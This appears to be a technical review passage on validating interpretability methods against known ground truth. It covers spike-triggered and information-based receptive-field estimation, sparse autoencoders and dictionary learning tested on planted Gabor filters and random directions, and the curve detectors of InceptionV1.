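PCA cannot identify the two original filters because the variance is equal throughout the plane. No better method could identify them either, because rotating the pair within the plane, for example by replacing g₀ and g₉₀ with the filters at phases 45° and 135°, leaves the sum of squares unchanged for every image. A neuron with the rotated pair would respond identically to one with the original pair, so the responses do not determine which pair is correct, and an answer key should not be limited to the original. A score based on principal angles avoids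 this problem.

Spike-triggered covariance also depends on the images. The standard form requires Gaussian noise, but Samengo and Gollisch extended it to other spherically symmetric distributions. If each image has 49 pixels and is scaled so that the squares of its pixel values add up to 49, a larger variance in the plane means a smaller variance elsewhere. For the energy model, the variance is 1.92 in the plane and 0.96 in each of the other 47 directions. The variance has changed from 1 in all 49 directions, so the relevant directions are those whose variance differs from the common value, 0.96. Photographs are not spherically symmetric even after whitening, so this extension does not cover them.

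### Maximally informative dimensions

Sharpee and colleagues wanted a method that would work with photographs and with any nonlinearity. They start with a candidate direction u and calculate s = u · x for each image. They then make one histogram of s for all images and another for the images that caused spikes, and measure how much the two differ:

I(u) = Σ P(s | spike) log₂ [P(s | spike) / P(s)]

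The sum runs over the bins of the histograms. I(u) is the information, in bits per spike, that the firing carries about the image's position along u. It is 0 if the histograms are identical. If a neuron fires for 5% of images and s determines exactly which ones, I(u) is log₂(1/0.05), or 4.3 bits. The algorithm changes u to increase I(u), but sometimes accepts a step that lowers it so that the search does not get stuck. It does not require assuming a shape for f, because the ratio of the two final histograms estimates f.

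For the model simple cell, Sharpee and colleagues used about 50,000 spikes, with the neuron firing for about 5% of the photograph patches. The direction they found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to the true filter, compared with 0.14 for the decorrelated average with unlimited data. The remaining error comes from the limited number of spikes and falls roughly in inverse proportion to it, so twice as many spikes should bring the similarity to about 0.96. Collecting more spikes is easy in a simulation but harder in an animal, where a cell that fires five times a second needs almost three hours to produce 50,000.

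They also tested the method on a model auditory neuron, using recordings of English and Russian prose. The spike-triggered averages for the two languages differed from each other and from the true filter, whereas the most informative directions nearly matched the true filter for both languages. Researchers can also compare the filters estimated from two sets of stimuli for a real neuron, whose true filter is unknown. If the estimates differ, either the method is at fault or the neuron has adapted to the stimuli.

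The model complex cell had two filters 90° apart in phase and fired if the output of either, ignoring sign, exceeded a threshold in the presence of noise. This rule differs from the energy model and makes the cell only approximately indifferent to phase. A grating halfway between the two filters' phases drives each filter at 71% of the strength it would at that filter's own phase, so a faint grating can push the output past the threshold at some phases but not at others.

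For this cell, the single most informative direction accounted for about 60% of the information in a spike, but a random direction often does as well because the pixels of photographs are so strongly correlated. Searching for two directions together raised the share to 90%, about the same as for the true pair. Searching for both at once is important because, with correlated images, the best single direction can lie partly outside the plane of the two filters. By showing the same images repeatedly, Sharpee and colleagues could estimate the total information without knowing the filters, so an experimenter studying a real neuron can use this total to decide when to stop adding directions.

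The two directions were rotated relative to the original filters, as expected, so Sharpee and colleagues instead compared the planes spanned by each pair. They report an overlap of 0.82 ± 0.07, which they describe as the dot product of the planes' normals. A plane in 900 dimensions has no single normal, but the usual generalisation is the product of the cosines of the two principal angles. If they used that measure, an overlap of 0.82 corresponds to two angles of about 25° each, assuming the angles are equal. The recovery was clearly better than chance but far from exact. Recovering more filters would be harder, because a histogram with 20 bins per direction has 400 cells for two directions and 8,000 for three.

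### Searching for invariances with neural networks

A newer approach is to train a neural network to predict a neuron's responses and then search for images that excite the network's copy of the neuron. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) point out in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* that searching for one best image yields a single Gabor patch for both simple and complex cells, so it doesn't show that complex cells respond regardless of phase.

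In *Learning Invariance Manifolds of Visual Sensory Neurons*, Baroni, Bashiri and colleagues (2022) instead look for the whole set of images that excite a neuron most. They train a second network that generates an image from one or two adjustable numbers. Training rewards images that strongly excite the neuron, and also rewards similar images for nearby settings of the numbers and different images for distant ones. For a complex cell, changing one number should shift the stripes of a Gabor patch through every phase.

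The experimenter must decide beforehand whether the numbers are periodic, meaning that the end of their range joins the beginning. Baroni and colleagues tried two periodic and two non-periodic numbers on Gabor-based model neurons.

| Model neuron | True set of best images | Two periodic numbers | Two non-periodic numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple cell | A single image | Single image | Single image |
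| Complex cell | A loop of phases | Whole loop, one number unused | Part of the loop |
| Indifferent to phase and angle | Two combined loops | Both loops, one per number | About half of each loop |
| Indifferent to phase and to a 90° range of angles | A loop and a line | Range covered twice, or sudden jumps | All the angles, half the phases |

The method usually found the right attributes, but how much of each it recovered depended on whether the assumed shape matched the true shape. With a living neuron, nobody knows the shape in advance, so it makes sense to try both settings.

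These simulations test only the second half of the procedure, the search for a neuron's best images. Baroni and colleagues optimised the images directly on the model neurons' formulas. For cells in the macaque visual cortex, they had to use a network trained on recorded responses to photographs, and that network may predict poorly for images unlike those photographs. Testing the full procedure would require generating noisy responses from a known Gabor neuron, training a network on them, and using that network to find the neuron's best images.

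In *Learning and Aligning Single-Neuron Invariance Manifolds in Visual Cortex*, Bashiri, Baroni and colleagues (2025) extended the method to compare neurons. They took the set of best images for one neuron, then shifted, rotated, scaled and sheared it to excite another neuron as much as possible. A simple cell's best image can fully excite a complex cell this way, but most of a complex cell's images leave a simple cell less excited, so each pair has to be compared in both directions. They tested this on 36 simulated neurons, six of each of six types, and grouping the neurons by the results recovered all six types.

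They then applied the method to 100 macaque neurons and found five groups, the two largest of which were simple and complex cells. They had no true grouping to compare with here, and chose the number of groups partly by looking at the images. To check that the images did not depend on one network, they trained a second network with a different architecture. The first network's images excited the second network's copies of the same neurons 89% as strongly as the second network's own images did. The two networks learned from the same recordings, though, so they could share some errors.

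Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, used simulated neurons both to test their method and to calibrate their measure of how much a neuron's preferred images vary. For each neuron, they searched for 20 images that differed as much as possible from one another while each produced at least 85% of the strongest response. Some variety is unavoidable under this rule, because a linear filter still gives 85% of its maximum response to a Gabor patch 32° away in phase. They therefore scaled the average difference between images so that it was 0 for an ideal simple cell and 1 for an ideal complex cell. In a test with 60 simulated cells of each kind, the images for simple cells resembled Gabor patches of one phase, and those for complex cells included different phases.

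Mouse neurons covered a continuous range on this scale. In many, one part of the receptive field required a fixed pattern, while the other responded to a texture however it was shifted. No simulated simple or complex cell has this property, so the simulations could not show whether the method would identify it correctly. Ding and colleagues instead showed the varied images to the same mice and recorded from the same neurons. On average, the images produced 75% of the response to each neuron's best image, compared with the 85% their network had predicted. This confirms that the varied images excite the neurons, but the recordings do not identify which filters inside the neurons' circuits produce the response.

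## Recovering planted filters with dictionary learning and sparse autoencoders

An experimenter estimating a simulated neuron's filter has the images and the neuron's response to each one. Dictionary learning uses only a collection of image patches or activation vectors, from which it estimates the dictionary elements and their coefficients together. To test it, an experimenter can choose a dictionary, combine a few of its elements in random amounts to make each patch, and compare the elements the method returns with the planted ones.

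### Olshausen and Field's artificial images

Olshausen and Field ran such a test in 1996, reportedly with three sets of artificial images. Each image contained a few bright or dark pixels in the first set, a few gratings in the second, and a few overlapping Gabor functions in the third. The algorithm started from random elements and recovered the planted patterns in all three sets.

The pixel and grating results are as informative as the Gabor results. An algorithm with a built-in preference for oriented edges would have returned edges from every set of images. This one returned pixels from images made of pixels and gratings from images made of gratings, so we can attribute the edges it learned from photographs to the photographs and their preparation.

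The test favoured the algorithm in one way, because every artificial image was a sum of a few elements, exactly as the algorithm assumes. Photographs don't fit this assumption, since one object hides another instead of adding to it. The test therefore shows that the algorithm can find the right dictionary when its assumptions hold, but not what it finds when they fail.

Another difference is that these images were made out of Gabor functions, whereas Dey and colleagues apply their bank of Gabor filters to photographs. To use the bank for this kind of test, an experimenter would make each patch by adding up a few of its 28 patterns.

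### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a dictionary. Its encoder turns an input x into a list of coefficients z, and its decoder uses them to reconstruct the input:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is a dictionary element. Training adjusts both matrices and both biases to minimize the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zⱼ

where λ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty. The coefficients are never negative, so this is the |z| penalty of sparse coding. As in sparse coding, something has to fix the lengths of the elements, usually at 1. Most SAEs are trained on the activations of language models, though researchers have also applied them to InceptionV1.

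Several variants replace the penalty or the ReLU with another way of making the coefficients sparse. JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. TopK keeps the k largest values for each input. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch of inputs, so the number of active elements can vary between inputs. The table shows the effect on two inputs. The JumpReLU threshold is 0.35, and the last two columns use an average of one active element per input.

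| Encoder values | ReLU | JumpReLU | TopK | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 1.2, 0.9, −0.5 | 0.3, 1.2, 0.9, 0 | 0, 1.2, 0.9, 0 | 0, 1.2, 0, 0 | 0, 1.2, 0.9, 0 |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0.4, −0.3 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0 | 0, 0, 0.4, 0 | 0, 0, 0.4, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

A fourth variant, the Matryoshka SAE, trains nested dictionaries, so that the first elements have to reconstruct the input reasonably well without the rest.

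An SAE differs from sparse coding mainly in how it computes the coefficients. Sparse coding searches for the best coefficients for each patch, and overlapping elements compete during the search. An SAE computes all the coefficients in one step. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, notes that computing them this way further restricts which elements an SAE can learn.

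Two Gabor filters with the same angle and phase, at frequencies of 0.25 and 0.3 cycles per pixel, have a cosine similarity of about 0.91. Suppose a patch contains only the first filter, and a sparse autoencoder's encoder uses the two filters as its weights. The encoder values are then 1 and about 0.91, so a threshold must fall between them to keep the active filter and remove the inactive one. Sparse coding would instead represent the patch with the first filter and set the second filter's coefficient to zero.

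An SAE can learn encoder weights that cancel the overlap, but this makes it more sensitive to noise. For two elements of length 1 with similarity s, the shortest weights that respond to one and ignore the other have length 1/√(1 − s²). That length is 2.4 for s = 0.91 and 5.0 for s = 0.98, and the encoder amplifies random pixel noise by the same factor. If the dictionary has more elements than the input has dimensions, no linear encoder can cancel every overlap, so the SAE has to rely on its threshold or its limit on active elements.

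Olshausen and Field's method also allowed negative coefficients, so one element could represent both a Gabor function and its negative. An SAE needs two elements for this because its coefficients cannot be negative.

### When the data determine a dictionary

No algorithm can recover a planted dictionary unless the data determine it uniquely. This requires enough samples, sparse enough coefficients, and dictionary elements that are not too similar.

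Counting the unknowns gives a minimum number of samples. Suppose each patch has 49 pixels and contains three of 28 planted filters. If every filter has length 1, there are 28 × 48 = 1,344 free weights to find, plus three coefficients per patch. N patches supply 49N numbers, so 49N must be at least 1,344 + 3N, which requires at least 30 patches. This minimum assumes that there is no noise and that we already know which filters are active in each patch. In practice, many more patches are needed, and every filter has to appear often enough to be distinguished from the others.

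Sparsity helps identify the individual elements from the data. If each patch contains only one of two elements, the patches lie along two lines that point in the directions of the elements. If every patch contains both in random positive and negative amounts, the patches fill a plane. When those amounts are Gaussian, the distribution of the patches does not determine which two directions the experimenter planted.

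Similar elements make the coefficients ambiguous. The coherence μ of a dictionary is the largest cosine similarity, ignoring sign, between any two of its elements. Tolooshams, Shen and Anandkumar (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators*, use a standard condition for a unique sparse description, which requires the number of active elements to be less than

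½ (1 + 1/μ)

For μ = 0.1 the limit is 5.5, for μ = 0.5 it is 1.5, and for μ = 0.98 it is 1.01. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a dictionary that violates it may still be recoverable. The condition matters most for overcomplete dictionaries, which have more elements than the data have effective dimensions. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* by Olshausen and Field (1997) studies dictionaries of this kind. Many sets of coefficients then give the same image, and sparsity is the only basis for choosing between them.

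Dorrell shows that similar elements can remain separate if they are often inactive together. He derived conditions that every optimum of the dictionary-learning loss must satisfy, however the data were produced. One of these conditions limits how similar two elements can be. Suppose the second element is inactive in at least some patches, and let m be the lowest value its coefficient reaches while the first element is inactive, divided by the coefficient's average over all patches. The pair can be stable only if their cosine similarity is at most 1 − m. If both elements are sometimes inactive together, m is 0 and any similarity is allowed. If the second coefficient never falls below half its average while the first element is inactive, a pair with a similarity above 0.5 is unstable, and the method can lower its loss by merging them.

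This condition applies to an ideal solution and does not guarantee that training will find it. Dorrell also cites a proof by Cui and colleagues (2026) that SAEs recover extremely sparse features if no two features have a positive dot product, a requirement that neighbouring Gabor filters do not meet.

### Overlap in a Gabor bank

The bank of Dey and colleagues has 28 filters, which form 378 pairs. We estimate from the formula for the similarity of two filters that about 11 of these pairs have a cosine similarity above 0.9, and that the most similar pair typically reaches about 0.98. At that similarity, the coherence condition guarantees a unique description only for patches with a single active filter.

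Without noise, the bank is easier to recover than this suggests. Its 28 filters are almost certainly linearly independent in the 49-dimensional space of patches, so exactly one set of coefficients fits each patch. But if two filters have a similarity of 0.98, replacing one with the other leaves only 4% of the squared length of a one-filter patch unexplained, and a little noise can hide that difference.

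In patches built from the bank, most filters are inactive most of the time, so by Dorrell's condition even very similar filters can remain separate. Photographs are harder because they contain edges of every angle and phase, not just 28 fixed patterns. Lewicki and Olshausen (1999) found that with more elements, their algorithm sampled position, orientation and scale more densely. Dorrell shows that larger dictionaries divide the data into finer categories. The number of angles in a dictionary learned from photographs therefore depends partly on the dictionary's size, and there is no fixed list of Gabor functions to recover.

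### A test with 3,200 planted directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. That is 32 directions per dimension, a ratio common in SAEs for language models. Earlier synthetic tests had typically used about two. Each sample was a sum of about 20 of the planted directions with random positive coefficients. They trained four kinds of SAE and gave each the correct dictionary size and the correct average number of active elements.

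The test measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the data. It measured recovery by each planted direction's highest cosine similarity to any learned element. In one version, all directions were equally likely to be active, while in the other their probabilities ranged from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 316,000, to imitate the uneven activity of features in language models.

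| SAE | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

With equal frequencies, the three unsuccessful variants explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a similarity above 0.8. With unequal frequencies, all four variants explained about 71%.

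TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to recover the directions, so the other variants must have failed because of their objectives or training. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. The result is still surprising, because TopK uses the same number of active directions for every sample, while the true number varied with a standard deviation of about 4.5, which BatchTopK can follow.

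An SAE can explain so much variance with the wrong directions because, with thousands to choose from, a good search can find 20 that fit almost any sample. As a rough calculation, if we draw 3,200 random directions unrelated to the planted ones, the best match for a given sample has a cosine similarity of about 0.34 and explains about 11% of the sample's squared length. If we subtract this part and repeat the search on the remainder, removing 11% each time, 20 directions explain about 90%. The later steps probably remove less, but even at half that rate the total would be 68%.

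An SAE can also reconstruct well while recovering few directions when some directions occur much more often than others. The SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most frequent directions. In this test, the most frequent 8% of directions account for about 55% of all activity, and the most frequent 43% for about 99%, so missing the rare ones adds little to the average reconstruction error.

Korznikov and colleagues found a similar gap in real activations. They trained SAEs on a language model, Gemma-2-2B, but required every dictionary element to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These SAEs lost only about 6% of the explained variance of ordinary ones. The restriction is fairly loose, since up to 36% of an element's squared length can still come from learned changes, but the result supports their suspicion that SAEs can reduce their loss through small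 adjustments and then stop improving before they find the true directions.

### What carries over to Gabor filters

The planted directions were random, so no two were as similar as neighbouring filters in a Gabor bank. Among all 5.1 million pairs, the highest cosine similarity would be about 0.5. A wrong element therefore usually gets a low score, whereas it can get a high one in a Gabor bank.

Suppose we draw a second bank with the same design as that of Dey and colleagues but different random parameters. We estimate from the similarity formula that about 85% of the planted filters would have a similarity above 0.8 to some filter in the second bank, and more than half would have one above 0.9. The second bank shares only the parameter ranges of the first, so a recovery rate of 85% at the 0.8 threshold could mean that an SAE had found roughly the right family of patterns without finding any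 individual filter. An experimenter should report the score of such an unrelated bank as a baseline.

One-to-one matching also matters more, and Korznikov and colleagues did not require it. If an SAE merged the two Gabor filters with a similarity of 0.98 into their average, that one element would have a similarity of 0.995 to each (the cosine of half the angle between them). Without one-to-one matching, the merged element would count as recovering both filters at any threshold up to 0.995.

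Strict thresholds can make recovery results depend on the random seed. Tajfar and Tajfar (2026), in *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, trained small dictionaries on synthetic data with three seeds, using a threshold that rises with the similarity of the planted features. For 55% of the features, whether they counted as recovered changed with the seed, while the average of the features' best similarities changed by at most 0.0054. AI systems drafted much of this preprint, and no outside mathematician has checked its proofs, but the instability was measured and does not depend on them. For the bank's closest pair, the same rule would set the threshold at 0.998. An average similarity, reported with the unrelated-bank baseline, would be a more stable measure.

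The effect of unequal frequencies probably carries over more directly. Diagonal structure is less common in photographs than horizontal or vertical structure, so an SAE could reconstruct photographs well while representing diagonal filters poorly. The failures with equal frequencies are harder to extend to the bank because its 28 patterns occupy a 49-dimensional space, which leaves an SAE far fewer ways to reconstruct a patch with the wrong elements. A fairer comparison would need a bank with many more filters than pixels.

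### Starting near the true filters

Tolooshams and colleagues planted kernels that could appear anywhere in a signal. Their convolutional SAE learns each kernel once and uses a map of coefficients to record where it occurs. They compared this SAE with a version that represents the kernels by their Fourier transforms.

The main test used five planted kernels with random values, each 99 points long with 64 channels. Each of the 50,000 signals contained a single kernel placed at a few positions. The learned kernels started as noisy copies of the true ones, and the error of the Fourier version converged to zero during training. The encoder corrected its coefficients 50 times in succession, each time accounting for what the current coefficients already explained. This restores the competition between coefficients in sparse coding, so the result does not show how well a one-step encoder would do.

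Starting training from noisy copies of the true kernels is a useful test of the objective. If training moves away from the true kernels, the objective or the encoder must favour some other solution. If training removes the noise, the true kernels are a stable solution, at least for errors of that size. But such a start cannot test whether training would find the kernels from scratch, because it supplies the correct number of kernels and an approximate version of each, and neither is available for a real network. Tolooshams and colleagues note that, as far as they know, existing theory guarantees recovery only from a close start.

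Starting a BatchTopK SAE at the planted directions could also help explain the failures that Korznikov and colleagues found. If the SAE stayed there during training, the failures would be due to the path that training takes from a random start. If it moved away, they would be due to its objective or encoder.

In another experiment, Tolooshams and colleagues used ten kernels that each contained a single frequency, which makes them more like Gabor filters. The learned kernels started with an average cosine similarity of only 0.33 to the true ones. Even so, they already contained substantial information about the true kernels, because unrelated random kernels of 99 points would typically have a similarity of about 0.1 in absolute value. The table shows how recovery depended on crowding, measured as the expected number of active coefficients within one kernel's length.

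| Active coefficients per kernel length | Final cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.94 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 |
| 1.39 | 0.82 |
| 2.38 | 0.57 |
| 4.75 | 0.56 |

The largest similarity was 0.31 between different kernels and 0.98 between a kernel and a shifted copy of itself. For these values, the coherence condition gives limits of 2.1 and 1.01 active coefficients, respectively. Recovery declined gradually as the signals became more crowded, without a sudden drop at either limit. Adding more copies of the same kernel reduced recovery more than adding different kernels, as expected from the higher similarity between shifted copies.

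A Gabor filter is hard to distinguish from a copy shifted slightly along its stripes. With σ = 2, a one-pixel shift in that direction leaves a similarity of about 0.94 to the original. A shift across the stripes changes the phase, so the similarity falls much faster. A convolutional SAE might therefore recover a filter's angle and frequency but not its exact position along an edge.

### Supplying the dictionary in advance

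Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, avoid the recovery problem by choosing the dictionary themselves. Their method, DictXAI, explains a classifier's decision in terms of patterns in the input. With the dictionary fixed, it first finds an image's coefficients by minimizing the sparse-coding loss with the |z| penalty. It then adds back whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct, so the classifier still receives the original image. Finally, it divides the classifier's output among the dictionary elements, for example by removing an element's contribution from the image and measuring how much the output changes.

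Schnake and colleagues built a dictionary of 10,001 elements for MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. It has one Gabor element for each combination of 20 angles, 20 sizes and 25 positions, plus one constant element for overall brightness. Every Gabor element has a round envelope, phase ψ = 0 and a wavelength of 2.5σ. They compared this dictionary with one of 800 elements learned from the digits. On the same 1,000 test images, the mean squared error was 0.032 with the Gabor dictionary and 0.017 with the learned one.

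Schnake and colleagues explain that a dictionary defined by formulas is not adapted to the data and needs many elements to cover a continuous range of parameters. The spacing of the grid probably adds to the error. Neighbouring angles are only 9° apart, so many elements are nearly duplicates, with a similarity of about 0.96. Neighbouring positions are 4.75 pixels apart. The envelope of the smallest elements falls to 42% of its peak halfway between two positions and to about 18% in the middle of four, so no small element is well placed to represent fine strokes there. A grid with fewer angles and more positions might reconstruct the digits better with the same number of elements.

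Despite their higher error, Gabor elements are not necessarily worse for explanation, because each one has a known angle, size and position, whereas someone has to interpret a learned element after training. The coefficients are still somewhat uncertain because the elements overlap, and a small change in the image can move weight from one element to its neighbour. With angles 9° apart, such a mistake changes the reported angle only slightly.

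In their main experiment on MNIST, Schnake and colleagues used a learned dictionary, removed artificial marks from the training images, retrained the classifier and measured its accuracy. They did not test whether the Gabor dictionary leads to correct explanations of a classifier. A classifier with a known Gabor layer would allow a direct test. An experimenter could make its output depend on edges at one angle and check whether DictXAI attributes the decision to dictionary elements at that angle.

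## Testing methods on the early layers of InceptionV1

Chris Olah and his co-workers at OpenAI examined the first five layers of InceptionV1 unit by unit and published a description of what the units respond to. These layers, conv2d0, conv2d1, conv2d2, mixed3a and mixed3b, have 1,056 units in total. Nobody planted features in InceptionV1, but researchers can compare a method's output with this description, as Dey and colleagues did when they checked PCA and ICA against the expected attributes of the first two layers.

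### How a reference description differs from ground truth

Experimenters choose the angle of each filter in a Gabor bank, such as 30°, so they know what it is. But they have to infer from evidence that a unit of InceptionV1 detects vertical edges, and they may be wrong. Olah's team sorted the units into families, which it described as ad hoc and defined by people.

The description is also incomplete. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers. That leaves about 200 of the 1,056 early units without a good explanation. If a method reports a feature that isn't in the description, the method may be wrong or the description may have missed the feature.

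Agreement between a method's results and an earlier description can also be misleading, because both may rely on the same tools. Dey and colleagues optimised images and judged them by eye, much as Olah's team had done. If optimised images exaggerate some attribute, both groups will see the exaggerated version, and their shared mistake will look like a success for the method.

Sometimes two descriptions of the same unit disagree. One automatic labelling procedure, which compares each unit's activations with labelled regions of photographs, matched a unit in mixed3b most closely with cats, whereas Olah's team thought the unit detected whiskers pointing left. The experimenter could look up the answer in a Gabor bank, but resolving the disagreement in InceptionV1 requires further tests, for example with drawings of whiskers without a cat.

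The weights are known exactly, so anyone can check a claim about which units excite or inhibit one another without relying on the names people have given the units. Explaining what a connection is for still requires interpretation.

### Complex Gabor units in conv2d1

The second layer, conv2d1, has a family of units that Olah's team called complex Gabors. Like a complex cell, each unit responds to edges of one orientation and tolerates changes in the edge's position and polarity.

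The layer is a 1×1 convolution, so each unit has a single weight for each of the 64 channels it receives from conv2d0. At every position it computes

h = ReLU(Σ v_k a_k + b)

where a_k is the activation of channel k at that position, v_k is the weight and b is the bias. A complex Gabor unit has positive weights for several Gabor filters of similar orientation. These include filters of opposite polarity, which matters most for its indifference to light and dark.

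The effect of combining filters is easy to calculate for an ideal grating. Before the ReLU, a filter with phase ψ responds to a grating with phase φ in proportion to cos(φ − ψ). The table shows how the sum of the rectified responses, with all weights equal to 1 and no bias, varies as φ goes through a full cycle.

| Phases of the filters | Lowest sum | Highest sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 1 |
| 0° and 180° | 0 | 1 |
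| 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° | 1 | 1.41 |
| Every 45° | 2.41 | 2.61 |

An opposite pair responds to both polarities, but its response drops to zero halfway between them. Adding a second pair removes those zeros, and with eight filters the response varies by only about 8%. The energy model of a complex cell gets a constant response from two filters by squaring their outputs, while a network with ReLUs needs more filters to come close.

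The units' tolerance also comes from a step between the two layers, where InceptionV1 keeps only the largest activation of each channel in every 3×3 neighbourhood, so the exact position of an edge matters less. The trained filters are irregular, and their opposite pairs are only approximate, so the real sums will vary more than those in the table.

Edge detectors in conv2d1 also receive inhibition from first-layer filters oriented at right angles to them. The horizontal lines in a crosshatched texture therefore reduce a vertical-edge unit's response, which would otherwise be as strong as its response to the vertical lines alone.

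### Ten curve detectors

Three layers later, mixed3b has 480 units, and ten of them respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each most strongly at a different orientation. Because a curve has an inside and an outside, it must rotate 360° before its orientation repeats, so ten evenly spaced detectors would be 36° apart.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, gave seven arguments that these units really detect curves:

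- Images optimised to excite them contain curves.
- The photographs that excite them most contain curves of the expected orientation.
- They respond as expected to drawn curves.
- When a photograph is turned, one detector's response fades as the next one's grows.
- Their incoming weights form a recognisable procedure for detecting curves.
- Later units that use them detect shapes with curves in them, such as circles and spirals.
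- A network with weights written by hand reproduces much of their behaviour.

Nick Cammarata and his colleagues tested the second argument most closely on one unit, number 379. Without seeing how strongly each image had activated the unit, Cammarata sorted more than 800 photographs by hand into four categories: curves, imperfect curves, curves turned more than 45° from the unit's own orientation, and images with no curve. The strongest activations came reliably from curves.

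Strong activations are rare, however. The unit activates for about 11% of images, usually weakly, and many of the images that activate it weakly do not show clear curves. The researchers therefore weighted each level of activation by its share of the unit's average output. For example, if a unit outputs 100 for 1% of images and 5 for another 10%, the strong activations contribute twice as much to its average output as the weak ones. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of unit 379's output.

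Cammarata and colleagues attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. They traced the activations back to units in the previous layer and found faint curves in many photographs labelled as having none. The tracing explains why the unit fired, but it relies on the network's own line and curve units to identify the curves. Having a second person label the same images would have checked the first set of labels more independently.

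Drawn curves avoid the labelling problem because the experimenter sets their orientation and radius. The units responded selectively to the orientation of drawn curves and tolerated a wide range of radii. The best drawings produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Changing the colour of a curve or filling it in made little difference. Straight edges, which are like curves of infinite radius, produced a partial response within a narrow band of orientations. The units responded to an angle made of two straight lines when either line matched the tangent of their preferred curve, and most strongly when both did.

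The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in orientation or radius could alter an activation by several standard deviations. The researchers saw similar fragility as early as the Gabor family in conv2d1. Averaging tuning curves over many images can hide these jumps.

Olah and colleagues wrote that the ten units together cover all 360°. But when they plotted the tuning of the mixed3b detectors around a circle, they found two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. They explained that double-curve detectors, which respond to curves at two orientations, help fill the gaps. Whether the family is complete therefore depends on which units count as members.

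### Writing the weights by hand

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used what they had learned from the weights to build a curve-detecting network from scratch. It combines Gabor filters into short line fragments, the fragments into longer lines and small early curves, and these into the final curve detectors. At each stage, a unit has positive weights for smaller pieces that lie along the shape it detects and run in the same direction as the shape.

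This copies the design of the trained network, where an early curve detector excites a later one of the same orientation through strong positive weights laid out in the shape of the curve. Early detectors of the opposite orientation inhibit the later one. Olah (2023) explained in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* that the weights rotate along with the features, so a person who understands the circuit for one orientation can produce the others by rotating it.

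That symmetry made the task manageable. The circuit has around 50,000 parameters, but the repetition leaves roughly fifty times less to understand. According to Olah, a small Python program filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers.

Cammarata and his co-workers compared the handwritten detectors with the trained ones on drawn curves. *Curve Circuits* reports that the artificial neurons "approximate the natural ones" over a range of radii and orientations. The match was closest for the properties the builders had tried to reproduce. The handwritten detectors handled different colours and textures less well than the trained ones, so the simple design leaves out some of what the trained weights do.

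Researchers can also compare handwritten neurons with the originals by swapping them in and measuring how well InceptionV1 classifies images. Neel Nanda's *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in interpretability, says that this "(mostly)" recovered the original performance, but gives no figure. It also lists how much performance handwritten curve detectors can recover as an open question, so his remark is weak evidence about the size of the effect.

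A figure for accuracy alone would not be enough either. The ten curve detectors are about 2% of the units in mixed3b, and InceptionV1 might classify most images correctly without them. The useful quantity is the share of the loss that the replacement restores:

R = (accuracy with handwritten units − accuracy with the units removed) / (original accuracy − accuracy with the units removed)

For example, suppose the original network has an accuracy of 69.0%, the network without curve detectors 68.0%, and the network with handwritten ones 68.3%. The network with handwritten detectors keeps 99% of the original accuracy, but R is only 30%. If removing the units barely lowers accuracy, R becomes unreliable, and the experimenter should use images for which curves matter more.

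### What rebuilding tests

A verbal description can be vague without anyone noticing. "Curve detectors are built from lines" doesn't specify how strong each connection is, where it acts or what prevents the unit from firing at a straight edge. Someone who writes the weights by hand has to decide all three. If the explanation omits a necessary step, such as inhibition from the opposite orientation, the rebuilt unit will probably respond to the wrong stimuli. Rebuilding a unit is therefore a harder test than naming it or predicting that it will fire for a curve.

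A test of an explanation can succeed even when the explanation is wrong, because different mechanisms can give the same responses to all the tested stimuli. Suppose a unit should fire only when two pieces of a curve are both present. Let a and b be the activations of the detectors for the two pieces. One circuit computes ReLU(a + b − 1). Another computes ReLU(a − ReLU(a − b)), which equals the smaller of a and b.

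| Activations a, b | First circuit | Second circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6, 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The circuits are indistinguishable on high-contrast drawings, which put each activation at 0 or 1, but they respond differently to a fainter curve. Testing whether their tuning matches over orientation and radius has the same limitation, because images can differ in many other attributes.

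Builders also know what result they want. Many people think that in vision, edge filters feed into line detectors and line detectors into curve detectors, and a competent programmer could follow that plan without seeing InceptionV1. Good tuning therefore shows that the plan works, but the evidence that InceptionV1 uses it comes from the trained weights.

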